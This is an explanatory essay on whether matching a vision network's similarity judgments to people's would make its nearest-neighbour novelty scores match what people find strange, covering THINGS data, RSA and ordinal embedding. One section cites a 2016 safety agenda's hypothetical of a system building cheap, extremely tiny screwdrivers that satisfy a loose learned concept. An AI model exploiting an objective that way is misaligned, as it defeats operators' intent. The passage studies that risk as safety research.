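# Do neural networks and people agree on what is similar, and would agreement make them find the same things strange?

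## What similarity has to do with judging something strange

A neural network that works on images turns each picture into a long list of numbers. Engineers treat the distance between two lists as a measure of how alike the pictures are. They also use these distances to detect novelty, giving a high novelty score to a picture that is far from every picture in a set of ordinary ones. If a network's distances matched people's judgments of similarity, would it also give high novelty scores to the things people find strange?

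Correcting a network's distances to match human similarity judgments may not make its novelty score match what people find strange, even though the score is computed only from those distances. People may not judge strangeness by comparing a thing with ordinary examples. Their similarity judgments may also determine different distances from the ones the score depends on.

### How a picture becomes a point

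Two photographs of the same cat can differ in nearly every pixel, so comparing images pixel by pixel tells us little about how similar they are. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic steps with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training so that the network does well at some task. Near the end of the chain, the network produces a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that summarises the image and gives its position in the network's feature space. A "pretrained" network has already been trained on a large general collection, so others can use its vectors without further training.

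The largest version of DINOv3, a vision network from Meta, has 6.7 billion parameters (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, *DINOv3*, 2025). It cuts each image into square patches 16 pixels on a side and works with vectors of 4,096 numbers. Few of those numbers need to correspond to anything a person could name, such as "furry" or "metal". The useful information is in which images end up close together.

That arrangement depends on the training task. In the oldest of the common tasks, people label images by class and the network learns to predict the labels. The standard version of ImageNet, the usual collection, has 1,000 classes. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, point out that the network only has to make the classes separable in its feature space, and can arrange them in any order. Nothing in the task directly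 pushes tabby cats closer to other breeds of cat than to raccoons.

Self-supervised training uses no labels. DINOv3 trains on ten crops of each photograph, two large and eight small, and learns to give matching outputs for crops of the same photograph. It also learns to predict the features of hidden patches. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion public Instagram images and selected 1.689 billion of them automatically to cover visual concepts evenly.

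Image-text training uses pictures paired with their captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced the best-known example, CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs. As *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains, training takes a batch of N images and N captions, then raises the similarity of the N real pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N possible pairs. Two pictures that would have similar captions should therefore end up near each other, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes.

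The training task affects which similarities a network learns. Captions seldom mention exact pose or measurements, so training on them doesn't push a network to record geometry, according to the review *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026). Training with labels, captions or some kinds of self-supervision does much to fix local structure (which images are close neighbours) but rather little to fix global structure (how the broad groups lie relative to one another). Muttenthaler and colleagues observe that once a cluster of images is far enough from everything else, moving it hardly changes the training score. Networks still arrange the broad groups somewhat sensibly, though training does not directly require it.

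### From distances to a novelty score

Researchers commonly compare two vectors by the angle between them. The cosine similarity of vectors x and y is

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖).

The cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length one, the squared straight-line distance equals 2 − 2 cos(x, y), so ranking neighbours by distance or by cosine gives the same order.

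Distances between images' vectors can serve as a simple novelty score. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) store the vectors of a reference set of normal images, scaled to length one. They compute a new image's distance to every stored vector and use the k-th smallest distance as its score. *Catalyst* (2026) describes a variant that averages the k smallest distances. A yes-or-no answer also requires a threshold, which is typically set so that 95% of normal images pass and can therefore be chosen without examples of anomalies.

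A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a feature space has just two numbers per image, and that the reference set consists of three photographs of ordinary screwdrivers, at (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0.8, 0.6). All three vectors have length one. Let the distance be one minus the cosine, and let the score be the average distance to the two nearest references, so k = 2. A screwdriver with an odd handle lands at (0.6, 0.8). Its cosines with the references are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.96, the two smallest distances are 0.04 and 0.20, and the score is 0.12. Three other new images go through the same steps:

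| New image | Position | Cosines with the three references | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain screwdriver | (0.936, 0.352) | 0.94, 1.00, 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Extremely tiny screwdriver | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.96, 0.84, 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Screwdriver with odd handle | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60, 0.80, 0.96 | 0.12 |
| Spoon | (0, 1) | 0.00, 0.28, 0.60 | 0.56 |

The usual measure of how good these scores are is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Masked Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2026) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal item. The formula in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) compares every anomaly with every normal item and gives the fraction of pairs in which the anomaly scores higher. If the tiny screwdriver and the spoon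 are the anomalies, and the plain screwdriver and the one with the odd handle are normal, there are four pairs. The spoon scores higher than both normal items, but the tiny screwdriver scores higher than only the plain one. The anomaly scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Random scores would give 50% on average.

If we change only the labels, so that people object to the odd handle and accept the tiny screwdriver as normal, the same four scores yield an AUROC of 100%. AUROC depends on the order of the scores and on someone's decision about what counts as an anomaly, so it reflects human judgment only as far as that decision does.

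*SubspaceAD* (2026) reports an AUROC of 99.5% for a nearest-neighbour method, AnomalyDINO, on MVTec-AD, a standard set of photographs of manufactured items with and without defects. So comparing an image with its nearest neighbours works extremely well on good features when "anomaly" means a manufacturing fault. The results also depend on how the network learned its features. On a benchmark of small photographs, Sun and colleagues kept the nearest-neighbour rule but trained the network with a method that draws images of the same class together, and the average AUROC rose from 94.55% to 97.93%.

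### Screwdrivers that nobody wanted

One reason to care about those faults is AI safety. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) sets out a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on keeping very capable AI systems under their operators' control. One of the agenda's eight topics is the conservative concept, a learned concept that includes ordinary instances and excludes highly atypical ones.

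Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system whose job is to make screwdrivers. The operators show it 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and they want it to produce a pretty average screwdriver. But the simplest rule that separates the two groups may well also include extremely tiny screwdrivers. These may be cheaper and easier to produce, so a system searching for the cheapest object that satisfies the rule could make one of them. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, optimizing it will often drive the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the result can be very bad.

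Choosing the smallest concept that fits the examples also fails, because that concept contains only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the training set. The system cannot duplicate any of them down to the precision of the scan, so it could not make a new object that qualifies.

The operators want something in between, but the obvious ways of getting it have flaws. If they train a classifier and ask the system for the object the classifier accepts with the highest confidence, they tend to get edge cases, because the negative examples seldom include anything like them. Requiring objects that a second network cannot distinguish from real examples may be too strict, because the system might lack the exact shades of paint on the originals. Taylor and colleagues say good anomaly detection would likely be a useful extension to many of these methods.

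Suppose an object counts as a screwdriver only if the classifier accepts it and its nearest-neighbour novelty score is below a threshold. A very strict threshold accepts almost nothing beyond the training examples, a moderate one also accepts new screwdrivers that resemble them, and a very loose one leaves the classifier's rule unchanged. In the toy case, a threshold of 0.11 accepts the tiny screwdriver and rejects the one with the odd handle. No threshold would do the reverse, because the score wrongly ranks the odd-handled screwdriver as more novel than the tiny one. If the features barely reflect size, anomaly detection gives no protection against objects that are strange in size.

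Taylor and colleagues similarly warn that if each example is reduced to its important features, and new objects are generated to match on those features alone, weird objects may count as matches. Elsewhere in the agenda, they suggest scoring a state of the world by its distance, in a feature space, from a state known to be good, such as one with a sandwich in the room. The score is useful only if the features put a real sandwich far from a printed picture of one. They are also unsure whether "conservative concept" names a natural kind or a loose family of intuitions about what is reasonable.

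A more ambitious remedy would be to give machines human-like concepts from the start, as Kaj Sotala proposed in a 2015 workshop paper (abstract in the post *My new paper*). It cites evidence that the human brain forms concepts with a fairly limited set of rules and mechanisms, which engineers might be able to copy. It also lists complications, including the body's role in human thought and the social nature of many concepts. Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2015) adds that there may be one best way to organise the data for a given task and kind of data, in which case people and machines could arrive at similar concepts by different mechanisms. Its main example is word vectors, where the step from "man" to "woman" also leads roughly from "king" to "queen".

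Sotala concedes the objection that a network trained on human sentences learns from them how people divide up the world. The same objection applies to captions and class labels. To check whether a network does divide the world as people do, Sotala suggests placing a person's brain activity and a machine's internal activity for the same concepts in a shared space, seeing whether the two have similar shapes, and possibly training the machine until they do. Much of the later work uses people's choices and ratings instead of brain scans, for instance by asking them to pick the odd one out of three pictures.

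### Alike, typical, strange

Choices of that kind measure similarity, a relation between particular things. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) notes that the psychologist Amos Tversky rejected the idea of similarity as distance in 1977 because people's judgments vary with context and are asymmetric, whereas a distance is the same in both directions. But Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can fit human judgments very well if the dimensions are reweighted for each context. So a network that agrees with people about similarity on a given task and in a given context may stop agreeing with them when the context changes.

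Typicality is how good an example of its category a thing is. *The Typicality Ranking Task* gives the standard illustration, in which a pigeon is a very good example of a bird and a penguin is a bad one. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch traced typicality to similarity. In her studies, which *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality* reviews, typical members were more like the rest of their category and less like members of contrasting ones. Some psychologists model categorization itself as comparison with known instances. These exemplar models account well for typicality effects, as *Premise typicality as feature inference decision-making in perceptual categories* notes, and they are closely related to the nearest-neighbour score. This is probably the best reason to expect that agreement on similarity would carry over to other judgments.

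Agreement about similarity does not automatically carry over to agreement about strangeness. Language models form broad categories much like people's, but *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) found that their vectors track typicality weakly. The study correlated human typicality ratings with the cosine between the vectors for an item's word and its category's word, such as "robin" and "bird". The better group of models reached correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40, while most text-generating models stayed below 0.15. The layers that best separated the categories preserved the order of typicality within them poorly. However, the cosine with a category's name differs from the distance to the category's nearest members, so the result is only indirect evidence against nearest-neighbour scores.

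Strangeness is different from atypicality. A penguin is an atypical bird, yet few visitors to a zoo would call it abnormal, while a typical screwdriver would be very strange inside a sandwich. Even familiarity can differ from typicality. The Cantonese speakers in *Category Exemplar Production Norms for Hong Kong Cantonese* rated "dog" 6.30 out of 7 for familiarity but hardly ever named it as a farm animal, so a dog in a farmyard is an atypical farm animal but an unremarkable sight. They rated "solar eclipse" only 4.25, below the average for its category, but named it more often than any other astronomical phenomenon.

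Anomaly benchmarks mostly don't make these distinctions. The standard test, which Muttenthaler and colleagues use, treats images of one class as normal and images of all other classes as anomalies. If cats are the normal class, an ordinary photograph of a truck counts as an anomaly, while a cat with two heads would count as normal. A high AUROC then means that the feature space separates cats from the other classes. The test doesn't include people's ratings of strangeness, so it can't show whether the anomaly scores would agree with them.

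## Measuring agreement between a network and people

Research on the kind of comparison Sotala proposed now spans cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys this research under the name "representational alignment", the degree to which two systems' internal representations agree.

Similarity is harder to measure in people than in networks. Anyone with a copy of a network can read its vectors directly, but researchers usually have to infer people's representations from their judgments. The result depends on how researchers ask for those judgments and how they turn the answers into a score.

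### Four ways to ask people

The most common method is to show people two things and ask them to rate how similar they are, for example from 1 (very dissimilar) to 9 (very similar). *A Comparison of the Spatial Arrangement Method and the Total-Set Pairwise Rating* (Verheyen, White and Storms, 2020) cites a count in which 65% of data sets on the similarity of concepts came from pair ratings. Ratings give degrees of similarity, but the number of pairs grows quickly. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n items, so 16 items need 120 ratings and 1,854 items would need 1.7 million. People may also change how they use the scale during the task, because they start rating before they know how different the later pairs will be.

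A faster method is to let people drag pictures around a screen until similar ones are close together. Each move changes an item's distance to all the others. Verheyen and colleagues had 48 students judge 16 birds, vegetables, vehicles and sports, with each student rating two of the categories and arranging the other two. Rating took just over 7 minutes per category and arranging just over 3. But the averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.96, against 0.88 for the arrangements. Reliability here is the correlation between the averages of two random halves of the group, corrected for the halves' smaller size. The arrangements would have needed about 3.5 times as many people to be as reliable as the ratings. Arranging also becomes slow for large sets. In *How face perception unfolds over time*, arranging 80 images took people about 70 minutes.

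A flat screen also limits what people can express. At most three points on it can be equally far from each other, so someone who finds four objects equally different cannot show this. Someone who cares about size, colour and use has to drop one or combine two. These problems partly cancel out across people because different people choose to show different things. Verheyen and colleagues found that the two methods' distances correlated at 0.87 to 0.95 when averaged over the group, but they advise against using arrangements to study how individuals differ.

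In a two-alternative forced choice, people see a reference and say which of two other items is more similar to it. *Core dimensions of human material perception* used this task on 600 photographs of materials, and the BAPPS and NIGHTS datasets, which researchers use to train perceptual metrics, contain the same kind of choice. Each answer gives one comparison between two similarities, while each answer in the odd-one-out task gives two. For example, someone who picks the candelabra as the odd one out from a cat, a dog and a candelabra has judged the cat and dog more similar to each other than either is to the candelabra.

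Choices don't require people to agree on what a rating of 7 means, or even to know how similar they find two things. But a single choice doesn't show how large the difference was, so researchers need many choices to estimate how similar things are. The third item also affects the answer. People judged chrome similar to moonstone when the third material was paper, but dissimilar when it was tin.

The usual odd-one-out task doesn't specify what kind of similarity people should judge. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* separated three kinds by asking some people about appearance, others about what the objects are for, and others about where they would find them. A network could agree with people on one of these but not the others, and an overall score from the usual task wouldn't show this.

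### The THINGS data

*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) describes 4.70 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people made online among 1,854 objects. The objects all have a common name in American English and include animals, foods, substances such as sand, and body parts. The researchers asked participants to focus on the objects and let them decide what made one odd. Participants earned $0.10 for 20 choices and typically took 2.8 seconds over each.

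There are 1.06 billion possible triplets of 1,854 objects. At the same rates, one answer to each would cost $5.3 million and take about 96 years of non-stop choosing. The data cover less than half a percent of the triplets, although each pair of objects appears about eight times on average. Hebart and colleagues fill the gaps with a model that describes each object by 66 numbers, such as how colourful or animal-related it is. The model uses these numbers to predict about 64% of choices correctly. An earlier version with 1.46 million choices and 49 numbers was about as accurate, so collecting more random triplets would probably not help much overall.

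Random triplets mostly test broad categories. If 50 of the objects were birds, only about one triplet in 54,000 would contain three birds, which is about 87 of the 4.70 million choices. Far more often, a bird appears with two unrelated things, or with another animal and a tool, and people can answer by noticing which objects are animals. Muttenthaler and colleagues, in their work on improving networks with these data, therefore treat the choices mainly as information about global structure.

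The data capture some finer differences. For seven of eight sets of ratings within a single category, such as animals or vehicles, the model with 66 numbers predicted people's ratings better than the earlier model. But the task used only one photograph per object, although the wider THINGS database has at least 12 of each. Its results can therefore be used to measure how people relate one kind of object to another, but not how they relate an ordinary screwdriver to an extremely tiny one, which is the comparison a novelty score for screwdrivers depends on.

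### From three similarities to a choice

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) use the THINGS choices to score networks in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*. For each triplet, they compute the cosine between the network's vectors for each pair of images. The pair with the highest cosine counts as the most similar, and the remaining image is the network's odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the fraction of triplets in which a person picked the same image, and guessing gives 33.3%.

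Suppose a network's similarities are 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.3 for cat and candelabra, and 0.2 for dog and candelabra. Its odd one out is the candelabra, because cat and dog are the most similar pair. It would still be the candelabra if the cat–dog similarity were only 0.31, so accuracy doesn't measure how close the decision was.

To keep that information, researchers turn the similarities into probabilities with a function called the softmax. Three images make three pairs. If the pairs' similarities are s₁, s₂ and s₃, the probability that a person finds the first pair the most similar is

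p₁ = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃).

The exponentials of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 are 2.23, 1.35 and 1.22, which add up to 4.80. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the model's prediction that about 46% of people will pick the candelabra, 28% the dog and 25% the cat.

A probability of 0.46 for the candelabra seems far too low for such an easy triplet. It is low because of the scale of the similarities. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the largest probability this formula can produce is 0.79. Multiplying all three similarities by ten raises the candelabra's probability to 0.99 but leaves the odd-one-out accuracy unchanged. The probabilities are only informative once someone has fitted the scale to people's choices.

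Muttenthaler and colleagues learn a linear transformation of a network's vectors, a matrix that stretches and mixes their entries. They choose the matrix that gives the highest probabilities to the pairs people judged most similar, with a penalty on large entries, and then test it on held-out objects. Accuracy after such a fit measures how well the transformed vectors agree with people, and distances between the original vectors may agree much less. A novelty score benefits from the fit only if it also uses the transformed vectors.

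Agreement can also depend on which layer the vectors come from. For networks trained on ImageNet labels, the 2022 comparison reports the higher accuracy from the last two layers. This is reasonable for measuring how well a network can do, but an engineer who uses the other layer may get worse agreement.

### Comparing whole tables of similarities

Ratings and arrangements give a similarity for every pair of items. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists these similarities and the network's similarities for the same pairs in the same order, then correlates the two lists. The two systems' vectors don't have to match entry by entry, so researchers can also use RSA to compare species, brain regions and models, as *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) describes.

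Here is an invented example with four items, which make six pairs:

| Pair | People's mean rating | Rank | Network's cosine | Rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat–dog | 8.1 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
| Spoon–truck | 3.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 5 | 9 |
| Dog–truck | 2.6 | 3 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| Cat–truck | 2.2 | 4 | 0.36 | 3 | 1 |
| Cat–spoon | 1.8 | 5 | 0.30 | 4 | 1 |
| Dog–spoon | 1.4 | 6 | 0.20 | 6 | 0 |

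The squared differences add up to 12. With m pairs and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (m(m² − 1)). Here m is 6, so the correlation is 1 − 72/210, or about 0.66. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, prefer ranks because people's judgments and a network's similarities are on different scales.

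The same table gives an odd-one-out accuracy. The four items form four triplets, and people and the network agree on the two that contain both the cat and the dog. In the other two, people group the spoon with the truck, perhaps because both are man-made, while the network groups the truck with the animal. The accuracy is therefore 50%. The network's one big mistake affects only one of the six pairs used in RSA, but it changes the answer to half the triplets.

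It also changes which items are nearest neighbours. The truck is closest to the spoon for people, but to the dog for the network. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) distinguishes global measures such as RSA from local ones that check whether each item has the same neighbours in both systems. A nearest-neighbour novelty score depends on a few small distances, so a local measure seems more relevant to it, but random triplets and whole-table correlations mostly measure global agreement.

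### How well could any model do?

People disagree about which item is the odd one out, so even a perfect model of their judgments would fail to predict many individual choices. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score a model could get. Muttenthaler and colleagues report in the 2022 comparison that researchers estimated the ceiling for THINGS at 67.22%, using 25 answers to each of 1,000 random triplets. Their 2024 paper uses 66.67%. Chance is 33.3%, so a network that scores 50% is about halfway between guessing and the ceiling.

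Hebart and colleagues found that when people saw the same triplet again after 16 to 20 others, they gave the same answer 86.34% of the time, compared with about 68% agreement between people. Much of the disagreement between people is therefore not carelessness. Some people may have remembered their first answer, so the true rate for one person could be lower. But the gap suggests that a model of a particular person could predict that person's answers considerably better than a model of people in general.

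One way to compute a ceiling is to take the share of people who gave the most popular answer to each triplet and average these shares. If 80% of people pick the candelabra, no fixed prediction can match more than 80% of their choices. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* uses this method, but each of its triplets had only one response, so it pooled triplets whose images came from the same classes.

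Such estimates are too high when each triplet has few answers. If two people guess at random, they agree a third of the time, which makes the top share 100%. The rest of the time, the top share is 50%. The average is 66.7%, about the same as the ceiling for THINGS, although no model could predict their guesses more than a third of the time.

Small numbers of answers can also make people look more consistent than they are. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* collected four answers per triplet in a task with two options, and counted people as consistent on the 83% of triplets where at least three answers agreed. Random guessing would produce that much agreement on 62.5% of triplets. All four answers were the same on 47% of triplets, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing, which is better evidence of real agreement.

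A model can also score above a noise ceiling if its score and the ceiling measure agreement with different things. Suppose that five people judge a triplet and four pick the candelabra. If we compare each person's choice with the majority choice of the other four, four of the five match, so human agreement is 80%. A model that picks the candelabra also matches 80% of the individual choices, but it scores 100% if we compare it with the majority choice. Muttenthaler and colleagues scored networks against the majority choice on the broad-category triplets of their Levels data. One network that they had trained to match people reached 68.56%, above the human agreement of 61.92%. The network predicts the typical answer while each person gives their own, so its higher score doesn't show that it judges similarity better than people do.

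RSA also has ceilings. To estimate one, *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* correlates each person's table with the average of everyone else's, then averages those correlations. The resulting number is a level of agreement that a good model could reasonably reach, though not a strict maximum.

### When the measures disagree

A network that looks human-like on one measure may look quite different on another. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, examined scores from Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares networks with brain recordings and behaviour. Across 80 networks with complete scores on 69 measures, the average correlation between measures was 0.198, and some pairs were negatively correlated. The two networks with the best overall scores ranked 71st and 75th on the brain measures alone.

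Ahlert and colleagues also compared 42 networks on odd-one-out accuracy. It correlated more with measures based on V1, an early stage of visual processing in the brain, than with other measures of behaviour. The overall ranking of the networks also depended on how the measures were combined. Ordering the networks by average rank gave a ranking that correlated only 0.47 with the original, which used average score. They conclude that, if the individual measures are sound, alignment with human perception has several dimensions.

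This is weaker evidence against measures of similarity than it may seem. Most of the 69 measures concern brain recordings or classification errors, so we should not expect them all to agree with similarity judgments. When Muttenthaler and colleagues compared odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS with RSA on two sets of arranged images, their main findings were the same on all three. So different ways of asking about similarity can agree quite well, even if similarity is a poor guide to other kinds of alignment.

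A more worrying problem is that the choice of images can inflate a score. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes two systems that receive the same two features of each item. One bases similarity on the straight-line distance between items, and the other on the angle between them. For a set of birds and bicycles, items that are close together also lie in similar directions, so the two tables correlate strongly. Dujmović and colleagues call this a mimic effect, since the systems work differently but look alike. For a set of dogs and aeroplanes, distance and angle no longer match closely, so the same two systems correlate weakly. They call this dependence on the test set a modulation effect.

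They also report both effects with data from human and primate brains, and argue that misleadingly high scores are likely because common image sets have nested categories. If almost any reasonable system separates animals from vehicles, very different systems will look similar on a test made of animals and vehicles.

RSA can also miss similarities that matter. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared small networks that had learned to compute two features of their inputs, and found that RSA can mislead when one feature dominates the vectors. In a simulation in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), patterns irrelevant to the task outweighed the relevant ones. But on recordings from monkeys, RSA correlated positively with the paper's alternative measure, so the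 problem may be smaller in practice. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows mathematically that many internal arrangements of a deep linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs, produce the same outputs. Unless another constraint fixes the table of similarities, the correlation between two networks with the same outputs can be almost anything.

Much of the criticism is about inferring similar mechanisms from similar tables. A novelty score uses only the distances, so it doesn't matter whether the network and people arrived at them in the same way. A mimic effect would be harmless if it held for every image we cared about, but the modulation effect means that it may not. A network could match people on ordinary photographs but not on odd ones, where the novelty score is supposed to help.

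Defenders of RSA can reply that it was only meant to compare how items are arranged. Dujmović and colleagues accept that many careful authors use "similar representations" as shorthand for this, but they think readers will still infer similar mechanisms. To make RSA's conclusions more reliable, Schütt's *Statistical inference on representational geometries* presents a method for estimating whether a result would hold for new participants and images by repeatedly resampling both. This accounts for chance differences in which participants and images were chosen, but if all the images are ordinary, resampling them cannot show whether the result would hold for strange ones.

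Another reply, recommended in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, is to combine global, local and other measures, since each can detect a mismatch that the others miss. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) proposes a stricter test for models of the brain, which compares a model's pattern of alignment across brain regions with the pattern found between brains. The dispute continues, and Ramirez (2026), in *Why “Convergent Evidence” and “Representational Similarity Analysis” Fail as Methodological Principles*, rejects RSA as a principle for vision science.

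*Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024) suggests the more practical step of changing the test images, guided by a theory of what should matter. For the screwdrivers, researchers could vary the size and the handle separately, ask people how similar each version is to an ordinary one, and check whether the network's distances change in the same way.

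## Formal argument: when matching similarities gives matching novelty scores

If a network's distances matched people's exactly, and both used the same reference set and scoring rule, their novelty scores would match too. The scoring rule uses only distances, so applying it to the same distances gives the same scores.

The argument treats people's similarity judgments as if they came from distances in their heads, although those judgments vary with context and can be asymmetric. "People's distances" here means the distances that best predict their judgments in one fixed context.

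### How much error a novelty score can tolerate

In practice the match will only be approximate. Suppose the distance from a new item to each reference differs by at most e between the network and people. Let s be the distance to the k-th nearest reference according to people. At least k references are within s of the item for people, so they are within s + e for the network, and the network's k-th smallest distance is at most s + e. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that it is at least s − e, so the two scores differ by at most e. If the score is instead the average of the k smallest distances, it also differs by at most e, because the same bound applies to each of the k smallest distances. These bounds hold even if the network and people disagree about which references are nearest.

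Suppose people score item A more than 2e higher than item B. The network's score for A can be at most e lower than people's, and its score for B at most e higher, so the network also scores A higher. The network may reverse the order of items whose scores from people are closer than that, so the AUROC can change by at most the fraction of anomaly–normal pairs whose scores from people are within 2e of each other.

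In the earlier toy case, the spoon scored 0.56 and the screwdriver with the odd handle scored 0.12. Their order stays the same as long as every distance is off by less than 0.22. But the scores of the odd-handled screwdriver and the tiny one differ by only about 0.02, so errors of just over 0.01 in the distances could reverse their order.

The distances also have to be on the same kind of scale. Multiplying them all by ten doesn't change the order of the novelty scores, but squaring them can when the score is an average. Suppose that A's two nearest references are at straight-line distances of 0.1 and 0.5, while B's are both at 0.32. The averages are 0.30 and 0.32, so B is more novel. For vectors of length one, one minus the cosine is half the squared distance, which gives averages of 0.065 and 0.051, so A is more novel. Two engineers with the same vectors and references could rank the items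 differently if one used straight-line distance and the other used one minus the cosine. Scoring by the distance to the k-th nearest reference avoids this problem, because squaring doesn't change the order of the distances.

### One strange item among a thousand

The bound depends on the largest error, but most alignment scores are averages. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) compares two systems by the similarity of the signals that a simple linear readout could extract from each. It distinguishes the best, worst and average cases across possible readout tasks, and finds that several common similarity measures correspond to the average case.

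A network can agree closely with people on average and still badly misplace one item. A set of 1,000 ordinary items and one strange item has 166,666,500 triplets, of which 499,500, or 0.3%, contain the strange item. A network that agrees with people about all the ordinary items can therefore misplace the strange one completely and lose at most 0.3 percentage points of odd-one-out accuracy. Representational similarity analysis is no more sensitive to the error, since the strange item is in only 1,000 of the 500,500 pairs, or 0.2%.

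To see what this can do to a novelty score, imagine 1,000 ordinary screwdrivers that differ only in the length of their handles. People place them at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000 along a line. The strange screwdriver has a handle of middling length and a shaft tied in a knot, and people place it 2,000 units away from the middle of the line. The network's features record the length of the handle but not the knot, so it places the strange screwdriver on the line at 500.5. Let each item's score be the distance to the nearest ordinary screwdriver other than itself:

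| Item | Score from people's distances | Score from the network's distances |
|---|---|---|
| Each ordinary screwdriver | 1 | 1 |
| Knotted screwdriver | 2,000 | 0.5 |

The knotted screwdriver goes from the most novel item to the least novel, and the AUROC falls from 100% to 0%. Odd-one-out accuracy stays above 99.7% if both systems break ties the same way. The largest distance error is about 2,000, so the bound guarantees nothing here. But the average error over all pairs is only about 3.5, about 1% of the average distance between two ordinary screwdrivers.

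If the test contains only ordinary things, as THINGS mostly does, misplacing the strange item costs nothing at all.

A real network is unlikely to be right about everything except one screwdriver. It uses the same features for many items, so a correction learned from ordinary things can carry over to strange ones. If people's judgments show that size matters more than the network's distances imply, giving size more weight will also help with extremely small screwdrivers. But this only works for features that vary among the items people judged. If every shaft was straight, their judgments can't show how much a knot matters. Researchers would have to include knotted screwdrivers and report accuracy on them separately.

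Some evidence also suggests that small errors in every distance are much harder to achieve than good average agreement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) examines the conjecture that as neural networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way. Across 204 pairs of models, agreement weakened as the test required their cosine similarities to match more closely, both for near neighbours and for global structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that a measure of whether two networks give items the same neighbours does not constrain the distances to those neighbours. Both papers compare networks with each other, so they are only indirect evidence about agreement with people.

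### What comparisons can determine

An odd-one-out choice shows which distances are larger, but not how large they are. Enough comparisons can still determine the distances almost completely. Researchers had conjectured this since the 1960s, and *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding* (Kleindessner and von Luxburg, 2014) proved it. If we know which of any two distances is larger, for a large set of points in a space with a known number of dimensions, we can approximately reconstruct the points up to a similarity transformation, which moves, rotates, reflects or uniformly resizes the whole set. None of these changes affects the order of novelty scores.

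This is because knowing that x is closer to a than to b places x on a's side of the boundary halfway between them. Each further answer rules out more of the space, and enough answers leave only a tiny region where x could be.

Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, extended the result to comparisons that share an item, such as whether a is closer to b or to c. Odd-one-out choices provide these comparisons. The proof assumes that the points come to fill a connected region. Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal and External Unfolding*, showed that if infinitely many known items fill a region of a space with at least two dimensions, comparisons with them can locate an item outside that region. This is encouraging for novelty detection, since a strange item may well lie outside the region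 of ordinary ones. Coda and Arias-Castro (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, proved similar results for cosine similarity.

With finitely many items, however, each can usually move a little without changing any answer. Ellenberg and Jain (2019), in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding*, bounded how far items on a line from 0 to 1 can move. If no place on the line is more than 0.01 from an item, their bound guarantees each position only to within about 0.16, after resizing. The actual error may be much smaller, but they also constructed sets in which it is nearly as large as the gaps between neighbouring items, which a nearest-neighbour score measures.

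The uncertainty is worse for items far from the references. An item moving away from a finite reference set in a straight line crosses the halfway boundary between any two references at most once. After the last crossing, its comparisons with the references stop changing, so they can't distinguish a distant item from one a thousand times farther away.

Ellenberg and Jain give an example with two separate clusters, which can be any distance apart without changing any triplet answers. If half the words in a study are colours and half are animals, people will reliably say that red is more like blue than like bird, but their answers don't show whether bird is ten times as far from red as blue is. Ellenberg and Jain think we shouldn't expect or want a method to produce such a number.

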